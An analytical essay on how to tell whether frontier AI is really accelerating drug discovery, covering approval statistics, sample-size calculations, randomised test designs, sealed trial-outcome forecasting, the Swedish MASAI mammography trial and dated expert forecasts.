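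Drug approvals haven't risen since ChatGPT appeared. According to SCI, a society for the chemical industry, the FDA approved 50 novel drugs in 2021, 37 in 2022, 55 in 2023, 50 in 2024 and 46 in 2025. BioCentury's *2025 FDA approvals* (2026) reports that the number of drugs that were the first of their kind was flat between 2024 and 2025, as was the number of those with new targets.

Frontier models came too late to influence most of these drugs. The yearly totals also vary so much that, if the swings of the last five years continue, one five-year average could differ from the next by about eight drugs a year by chance alone. AI would have to raise approvals by roughly a sixth before anyone could be confident that the increase wasn't chance.

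The number of new targets should change much sooner, but L.E.K.'s yearly count was far lower in 2024 than before the pandemic. Companies chose most of the 2024 targets before frontier models could have helped much, so the fall isn't evidence that AI has failed, but anyone who says drug discovery is already accelerating has to explain the fall.

The number of trial starts is easy to misread. One drug may start trials for several diseases, cheap design tools can add more drugs for the same 37 crowded targets, and a shortage of investment can reduce the number of trials even while AI makes each candidate cheaper. The number of trials for targets never before tested in people would be more informative than the total. Trials were also getting longer before language models arrived. OpenAI cites an average of 83.1 months for 2008–2013 and 89.8 months for 2014–2018.

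### Delay or no effect

Flat totals might mean that AI's benefits are still to come, or that they are small. People who expect a delay often point to computers. In 1987, when Robert Solow remarked that the computer age was not showing up in the productivity statistics, businesses had been buying computers for decades. American productivity growth then roughly doubled in the mid-1990s, from about 1.5% a year to about 3%, and economists credit computers with much of the increase. The faster growth lasted about ten years.

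In 1990, the economic historian Paul David compared computers with electric motors. Factory owners at first replaced the steam engine with one large motor and kept the old system of shafts and belts. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, when owners had rebuilt their factories with a motor on each machine. Most biologists now use AI somewhat as factory owners first used motors. It gives them a better search engine or editor, but their laboratories otherwise work as before. Innovation Growth Lab likewise argues that transformative effects probably require researchers to integrate AI closely with their existing methods or to change those methods.

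Eroom's law is a less encouraging precedent. Someone who predicted in 1990 that computers would transform drug approvals after a delay would still have been waiting in 2010. People who predict a delay can use it to explain away any disappointing result unless they also say when it should end.

AI could also be providing a real benefit despite a flat total if the work is getting harder. Up to 2010, approvals per dollar were falling so fast that productivity would have had to improve by about 8% a year just to keep them level. But that decline stopped more than a decade before ChatGPT, so increasing difficulty is now a weaker explanation for why AI's benefits wouldn't show up in the total.

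The table shows what each reading predicts for research that began in 2025. The dates assume that a project takes two and a half to four years to reach human trials. Insilico took about two and a half years with rentosertib, and four years is usual.

| Indicator | When it should respond | If the benefits are only delayed | If AI mostly helps with writing and molecule design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Papers and preprints | 2025–2026 | Rise | Rise |
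| Binding tests on little-studied proteins | 2026–2028 | Rise | Little change |
| New targets per year | 2027–2029 | Rise | Little change |
| Trial starts | 2027–2029 | Rise, many for new targets | Rise, mostly for familiar targets |
| Phase II success rate | 2031–2034 | Rises | Little change |
| Approvals | About 2037 | Rise | Little change |

The increase in papers that Kusumegi and colleagues found fits either reading, so it can't show which is right. The earliest useful signs are tests on little-studied proteins and the number of new targets. Models will keep improving, so if the number of new targets is disappointing in 2027, an optimist could fairly reply that the 2025 models were too weak. For the same reply to work in 2030, the much stronger models of 2026 would also have to have been too weak.

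## Tests that would tell real acceleration from projection

A company that used a frontier model to choose a drug target in 2025 probably won't have an approved drug before about 2037. Investors, research funders and governments have to decide before then how much to expect from AI in medicine. Most of the evidence they will have when they decide is only loosely connected to patients' health, so its usefulness depends heavily on how researchers collect it.

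### How close the evidence comes to patients

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast | What informed people expect and, later, how good their judgement was | Whether it will happen |
| Benchmark score | A model can answer questions of a known kind | Whether it helps anyone do research |
| Laboratory result | A molecule binds, or a drug changes cells | Whether the same happens in a patient |
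| Changed decision | Researchers acted differently because of the tool | Whether the new choice was better |
| Phase II success | A drug does something useful in patients, often on an early measure | Whether the benefit lasts and outweighs the harm |
| Approval | A regulator thinks the benefits exceed the risks | Whether the drug would exist without AI |
| Deaths averted | People live longer | How much of the gain came from AI |

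Evidence further down the table is closer to what patients care about, but it isn't necessarily better evidence about AI. A randomised laboratory experiment can show quite conclusively that AI helped with something small. A fall in cancer deaths matters far more, but people also smoke less and see doctors earlier, so it is hard to say how much AI contributed.

Benchmarks are most useful for ruling out weak models, since a model that can't answer chemistry questions is unlikely to be a good chemist. A high score is less informative. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), the best models beat the average human expert on ChemBench, a set of more than 2,700 chemistry questions, but still struggled with some basic tasks and could not reproduce published research.

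### What a fair comparison needs

Tests first need a fixed definition of an AI-derived drug, because each compiler of a list currently decides what counts. Suppose AI raises Phase II success from 30% to 45% when it chooses the target, but half the drugs on a list are there only because a company used AI for something minor. If those drugs succeed at the usual 30%, the whole list will succeed 37.5% of the time, and the measured effect will be half the real one. Compilers should specify which step the software must have performed, and do so before they know any results.

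A test has to compare AI-derived drugs with other drugs that address equally hard problems. For example, drugs for familiar targets might pass Phase II 40% of the time and drugs for new targets 20%, whether or not AI was used. If four fifths of the AI-derived drugs have familiar targets, they will pass 36% of the time, while a comparison group split evenly between familiar and new targets will pass 30% of the time. That six-point difference would look like a benefit of AI but would come entirely from the mix of targets.

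Even a comparison of well-matched drugs can't fully show what would have happened without the AI. If another company would have found much the same drug two years later, the AI gave patients the drug two years earlier, not the whole benefit of the drug. Companies also improve for other reasons, as AstraZeneca did by demanding better evidence. A company that adopts AI and tightens its standards in the same year can't credit the whole improvement to AI.

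Researchers should also name the main outcome before they start. If they measure five unrelated outcomes and AI affects none of them, there is still a 23% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% level.

The success rate for AI-derived drugs has to include the failures. If ten of these drugs enter Phase II and three pass, the rate is 30%. If companies keep the AI label on the three successes but drop it from half of the failures, the rate appears to be 46%. That 16-point increase is as large as the improvement many people hope AI will bring. Trial registries could prevent this by having companies declare, when a drug first enters human trials, which software they used and what it did.

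The last requirement is to separate the general model's contribution from that of the specialised tools. A laboratory could run the same design project with both, with the general model alone, with the specialised tools alone, and with neither. This is affordable for protein binders, which cost little to test, but not for Phase III trials.

### Does the tool improve decisions?

Shaywitz and his co-authors distinguish between validating a model and validating a process. Researchers validate a model by measuring how accurate its predictions are. To validate a process, they have to check whether a team that uses the model makes better decisions, for example by running a different experiment, advancing a different compound or stopping a weak programme.

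An accurate model can fail this second test. A correct warning that a drug is weak has no value if the team already planned to stop it, or if the warning comes after the company has committed to the trial. A simple way to measure a model's influence is to have the team write down its decision, read the model's advice and then decide again.

It is much harder to tell whether the second decision was better. When a company stops a drug, no trial follows, and nobody learns whether the drug would have worked.

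In the earlier worked example, 29 of every 100 drugs that enter Phase II would pass. Suppose the company stops 50 of those 100 before Phase II on an AI tool's advice, and the advice is right about 45 and wrong about five. Of the 50 drugs that go ahead, 24 pass, so the Phase II success rate rises from 29% to 48%. But the company ends up with about 13 approvals instead of 15, and each one costs $1.22 billion instead of $1.20 billion. The money it saves on Phase II trials doesn't quite make up for losing five drugs that would have passed, because it had already paid for their discovery, animal tests and Phase I.

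A higher success rate is therefore incomplete evidence unless the company also reports how many drugs it stopped. To estimate how many it stopped wrongly, the company could pick ten of the 50 at random and test them anyway. About one of the ten will pass if the tool is as good as in the example, and about three will pass if it has no predictive value. Ten drugs are too few to distinguish these cases reliably, and their Phase II trials would cost $400 million, so companies would need to pool their results or find a cheaper design.

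### How many drugs a test needs

To compare two success rates, *p₁* and *p₂*, researchers need roughly this many drugs in each group:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p₁*(1 − *p₁*) + *p₂*(1 − *p₂*)] / (*p₂* − *p₁*)².

The constants 1.96 and 0.84 are the ones in the calculation for cancer trials. The table uses 30% as the Phase II success rate without AI.

| Success rate with AI | Drugs needed in each group |
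|---|---|
| 35% | 1,370 |
| 40% | 350 |
| 45% | 160 |
| 60% | 40 |

In the recent counts, only eight or ten AI-derived drugs had completed Phase II. If 20 more finish each year, the total will reach 160 in about eight years. With the loose list described above, where AI contributed to only half the drugs, detecting the same benefit would take 620 drugs per group.

Drugs aimed at the same target tend to succeed or fail together, so they provide less evidence than the same number of independent drugs. If there are four drugs per target and the correlation between their results is 0.3, the number of drugs needed rises by a factor of 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9, from 160 to about 300.

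Very large effects take fewer drugs to detect. If AI doubles Phase II success, 40 drugs in each group will probably be enough to show it, and there could be good evidence by the early 2030s. If the AI group does no better than the other, a doubling becomes hard to believe, but a rise in the success rate to 45% would still be quite possible.

### Giving AI to some teams by lottery

The most convincing design would assign drug programmes at random. Several companies could give half of their new programmes a frontier model connected to company data and specialised tools, and run the other half as usual. The model would also write advice for the second group, but an outside body would keep it sealed until the trials finished. Researchers could then compare the two groups' success rates. They could also check, without paying for extra trials, whether the drugs the sealed advice recommended stopping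 had failed.

Scientists in the second group will still have ChatGPT on their phones. If 40% of that group's programmes get as much help from AI as the programmes in the first group, the measured effect shrinks to 60% of its true size, and the number of drugs the trial needs almost triples. No company could sensibly ban general models for ten years, so a realistic trial would compare extra AI support with ordinary use. It should also assign whole teams or sites to each group, because people who work together share ideas.

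A single large company could test speed much sooner. If projects take four years on average to reach human trials, with a standard deviation of 16 months, about 28 projects in each group would be enough to detect a saving of one year. The company would also have to check that the faster projects produced equally good candidates, perhaps by having reviewers score them without knowing which group they came from.

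University laboratories might prefer a staggered start, in which every laboratory eventually gets the AI and a lottery decides which ones get it first. Researchers then compare laboratories that have it with those still waiting in the same month, so a general improvement in the field affects both groups. If the most eager laboratories went first, the comparison would partly measure their enthusiasm. The study that MIT disavowed claimed to describe an experiment of this kind, which is a good reason to have an outside body hold the assignment list and the raw data.

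AI models change before these studies can finish, so laboratories that start in the second year may get a much better model than those that started in the first. Researchers can keep every laboratory on the same version and get a precise answer about an obsolete model, or allow upgrades and get a less precise answer about AI as people actually use it. Allowing upgrades is probably more useful, provided researchers record which version each laboratory had.

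### Sealed predictions of trial results

Forecasting trial results is a faster test because hundreds of trials are already running. If a model predicts the results before anyone knows them, researchers can directly measure how well the forecasts match what happens in patients. Scannell and Bosley regard this correlation as crucial.

*Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026) shows that tests on old trials can be very misleading. Fezzi had four language models estimate the chance that each of 675 Phase III cancer trials had run to completion. The score was the probability that a model would rate a randomly chosen completed trial above a randomly chosen stopped one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.923.

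Some of that came from a clue in the registry. When a trial stops early, the registry replaces the planned number of patients with the number who actually enrolled. The ratio of actual to planned patients scored 0.755 alone, higher than an ordinary machine-learning program using all the structured information (0.716). The language models were given only the actual number, and removing it lowered their scores only slightly, because they could also identify the trials. When Fezzi removed the titles and registration numbers, Claude still returned the exact eight-digit registration number for 69% of the trials.

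Fezzi then used 136 trials whose status became final after GPT-5.5's training data ended in December 2025. Claude scored 0.722, and the other three models scored between 0.57 and 0.65. Claude's training data run to June 2026, so it could have seen some of these outcomes. But its lead over GPT-5.5 was no larger on these trials, which suggests that memory doesn't explain the lead. On the 43 trials that finished later still, Claude scored 0.824, though only nine of them had stopped early.

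A score of 0.722 is better than guessing, but a trial can be completed without showing that the drug works. Among the stopped trials in Fezzi's full collection, the stated reason was lack of efficacy for 16% and trouble enrolling patients for 28%. A model could do fairly well by predicting which trials will have trouble recruiting. That would help a company plan its trials, but it wouldn't require any insight into disease.

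*CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest that comes closer. Four times a year, anyone may submit predictions about running trials, such as whether the drug will do significantly better than the comparison treatment on a named outcome. The organisers score only trials with no public results before the deadline. Researchers spent two to four hours checking each of 50 trials and confirmed that 49 met this rule, but for the other they found a blurry photograph of a conference poster on LinkedIn.

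On two practice sets covering 554 trials from 2025, simple statistical programs did about as well as language models and sometimes better. Letting the models search the web gave mixed results. The first live round closed on 31 May 2026, so newer models can now be tested under the same conditions.

For the dispute about medicine, it would help to also compare the model with a panel of experienced drug developers and with a rule that gives every trial the average success rate for its disease and phase. If a frontier model predicted Phase II results clearly better than both, that would be strong evidence against the sceptics. If it only matched the rule, a tool built on the same model could design better molecules, but the choice of targets would still be guesswork.

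### The Swedish mammography trial

Medical AI can meet a high standard of evidence. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports results from MASAI, a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI. Two radiologists read every image in the group without AI. In the other group, software sent low-risk images to one radiologist and high-risk images to two, and marked suspicious areas. The trial tested a specialised system, so it isn't evidence about Claude or ChatGPT, but its design is worth copying.

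The researchers chose in advance to use the rate of interval cancers as their main outcome. Doctors diagnose these cancers between screening rounds or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening. They are cancers that screening missed or that grew quickly afterwards, and they are often aggressive. The researchers also decided in advance to call AI screening "non-inferior", or acceptably close to ordinary screening, only if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher.

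There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.65 to 1.18, so AI narrowly passed the test. The headline of ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) claimed more than this. The counts were 82 and 93, a difference that chance could easily produce. By the formula above, reliably detecting a 12% reduction would take nearly 1.2 million women.

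Other results were clearer. Screening caught 80.5% of the cancers in the AI group and 73.8% in the other group, without increasing false alarms, and in an earlier analysis, radiologists had 44% less reading to do. A hospital short of radiologists could reasonably adopt the software on this evidence.

The totals give some reason for caution, however. Doctors diagnosed 420 cancers in the AI group and 355 in the control group, counting those found at screening and in the two years afterwards. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of women with cancer. AI screening found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the 65 extra cancers would have become dangerous later, and finding them early may save lives, but others might never have caused harm, and those women had treatment they didn't need. Later screening rounds should help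 show how many there were of each kind.

Even this trial doesn't show that AI saves lives, because it didn't count deaths. It also can't separate the effect of sorting the images from the effect of marking suspicious areas. It took almost five years from the first participant to the full results, although the software gives an answer in seconds. A drug programme started with AI would take at least twice as long.

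### Three claims

After the binder campaign, Adaptyv wrote that Claude was "at least expert-level" at running protein design tools. The campaign does well on several requirements: the laboratories worked blind, Anthropic published the failures, and binding was the obvious outcome to measure. But it did not include a matched comparison between Claude and either experts or a simple script. Anthropic would need that comparison to call the result expert-level, and it would take a few weeks and cost very little by the standards of drug research.

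If the FDA approves zasocitinib in early 2027, journalists will probably credit AI with discovering it. Takeda's randomised trials are excellent evidence that the drug works, but they didn't compare AI with ordinary chemistry. The definition of an AI-discovered drug is also unsettled. *How many AI-generated drugs will be approved by the FDA*, a question on the prediction market Manifold, counts only drugs for which AI helped to generate the molecule, and excludes those for which it only found the target. A test of whether AI can find new targets would need almost the opposite rule, which would exclude zasocitinib.

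Nobody can yet test Amodei's forecast that cancer will be a relic of the past in less than a decade, but people can agree now on how to judge it. A 90% fall in the age-adjusted death rate seems a fair reading of "relic". The American rate has been falling by a little over 1% a year, so it would probably fall by another 12% or so by 2036 without any new contribution from AI. A 90% fall by then would require a drop of about 21% every year. If the rate fell by 30%, the forecast would have failed, but AI might have contributed to the fastest progress against cancer on record, which a debate over the word "relic" alone would miss.

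### Forecasts already on record

The deadlines for some earlier forecasts have passed. BioPharm International's *CPHI Annual Report Predicts AI Transformation of All Drug Development Processes* describes a 2023 industry survey in which a fifth of respondents expected the FDA to approve a drug fully discovered and developed by AI within two years, which did not happen. Another 42% expected approval within two to five years, and that period has not ended. The probability on Manifold's play-money market *Will an AI-designed drug get FDA approval by the end of 2025?* fell from 30% early in 2025 to 9% in December, and the FDA approved no such drug by the deadline.

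Other forecasts would be hard to prove wrong. Quartz's *Optimism for AI-powered drug discovery is rising* reports a survey in which 15% of people in the industry said AI was already doing transformative work, and three quarters expected it to transform drug discovery by 2030. Without an agreed meaning of "transform", both optimists and sceptics will be able to say in 2030 that they were right. Axios' *How AI is supercharging drug development* (2026) reports a survey suggesting that new drug programmes could grow by more than 10% in three to five years. But the number of active programmes nearly doubled between 2015 and 2024, so this forecast could come true even if growth slowed.

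*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) asked 339 experts, mostly from computer science, economics, industry and policy, what share of sales of newly approved American drugs would come from AI-discovered ones. The combined answers had a median of 2.5% for 2027, 6% for 2030 and 23% for 2040. For 2040, a quarter of the experts gave 10% or less, and another quarter gave 50% or more.

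The 2030 figure is more optimistic than it looks, because the question counts drugs discovered with AI methods available after 2022, and at ordinary speed few of those would reach the market before the mid-2030s. Either the panel expects some very fast development or many members read the definition loosely. The sales figures also depend on a few products, since new drugs earn a mean of $600 million in their third year but a median of $260 million. Only drugs approved in the year in question or the year before count, so the 2027 answer could depend largely on whether the judges accept zasocitinib as AI-discovered.

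Insilico's head, Zhavoronkov, predicted in 2025 that the first fully AI-designed drugs could reach patients within five to six years, according to MedPath's *Insilico Medicine Predicts First AI-Designed Drugs to Reach Market by 2030*. Rentosertib's main Phase III results are due in October 2029, so that timetable is possible if the results are good. Regulators may change more slowly. Forecasters in RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will the FDA accept an Investigational New Drug (IND) application* gave a 9% chance that by the end of 2035 the FDA will accept an application for human trials of a new drug supported only by computer evidence, with no cell or animal tests.

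*Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the Forecasting Research Institute's later survey of the expert panel from June and July 2026, reports that tuberculosis, HIV and malaria killed about 2.5 million people in 2023. The median expert expects 1.65 million deaths from these diseases in 2050 if AI progresses slowly and 500,000 if it progresses rapidly. Many forecasters doubted that new treatments would make much difference soon, because poverty and weak health systems cause so many of these deaths. The median forecast for American life expectancy in 2100 is 85 years with slow progress and 95 with rapid progress, compared with 79 now. Even in the rapid scenario, then, these experts expect large gains over decades, and nothing close to the end of disease by 2036.

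### What the three views predict

None of the three camps has published a full set of dated predictions, so the figures below are what their arguments seem to imply. Some people in each camp would choose different figures.

| By | Measure | AI brings large returns within a decade | Knowledge of disease is the limit | Trials and institutions set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | Approval of zasocitinib | Likely | Likely | Likely |
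| 2028 | Sealed predictions of Phase II results | Models clearly beat experienced developers | Models do little better than average success rates | Either is possible |
| 2029 | New targets entering development each year (30 in 2024) | Well over 100 | Under 100 | Over 100 is possible |
| 2030 | AI-discovered share of new-drug sales (expert median 6%) | Over 15% | A few per cent | A few per cent |
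| 2033 | Phase II success when a frontier model chose the target | 60% or more | About 30% | 45% or more is possible |
| 2035 | Time from first human trial to approval for the strongest drugs | One to three years | Close to today's | Close to today's, unless the rules change |
| 2035 | FDA accepts computer evidence alone before human trials (forecast 9%) | Quite possible | Very unlikely | Very unlikely |
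| 2036 | New drugs approved each year in the United States (46 in 2025) | Several hundred | About 50 | 50 to 75 |
| 2036 | American cancer death rate compared with 2026 | Down about 90% | Down 10–15% | Down 10–20% |

The approval of zasocitinib wouldn't distinguish between the three views, because people who hold any of them expect it. Sealed predictions and the number of new targets are the earliest good tests. A higher Phase II success rate could also fit the view that knowledge is the limit if it followed a large effort to measure human disease, so researchers should record where the model's information came from.

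The results may well be mixed. If Phase II success rises to 45% but drugs still take about ten years to get from the first human trial to approval, then Koller and Scannell were too pessimistic about what AI could learn from existing data, and Teslo was right about trials. If strong drugs start to win approval within three years while Phase II success stays near 30%, then regulators have removed a large obstacle, but companies are still choosing the wrong targets most of the time.
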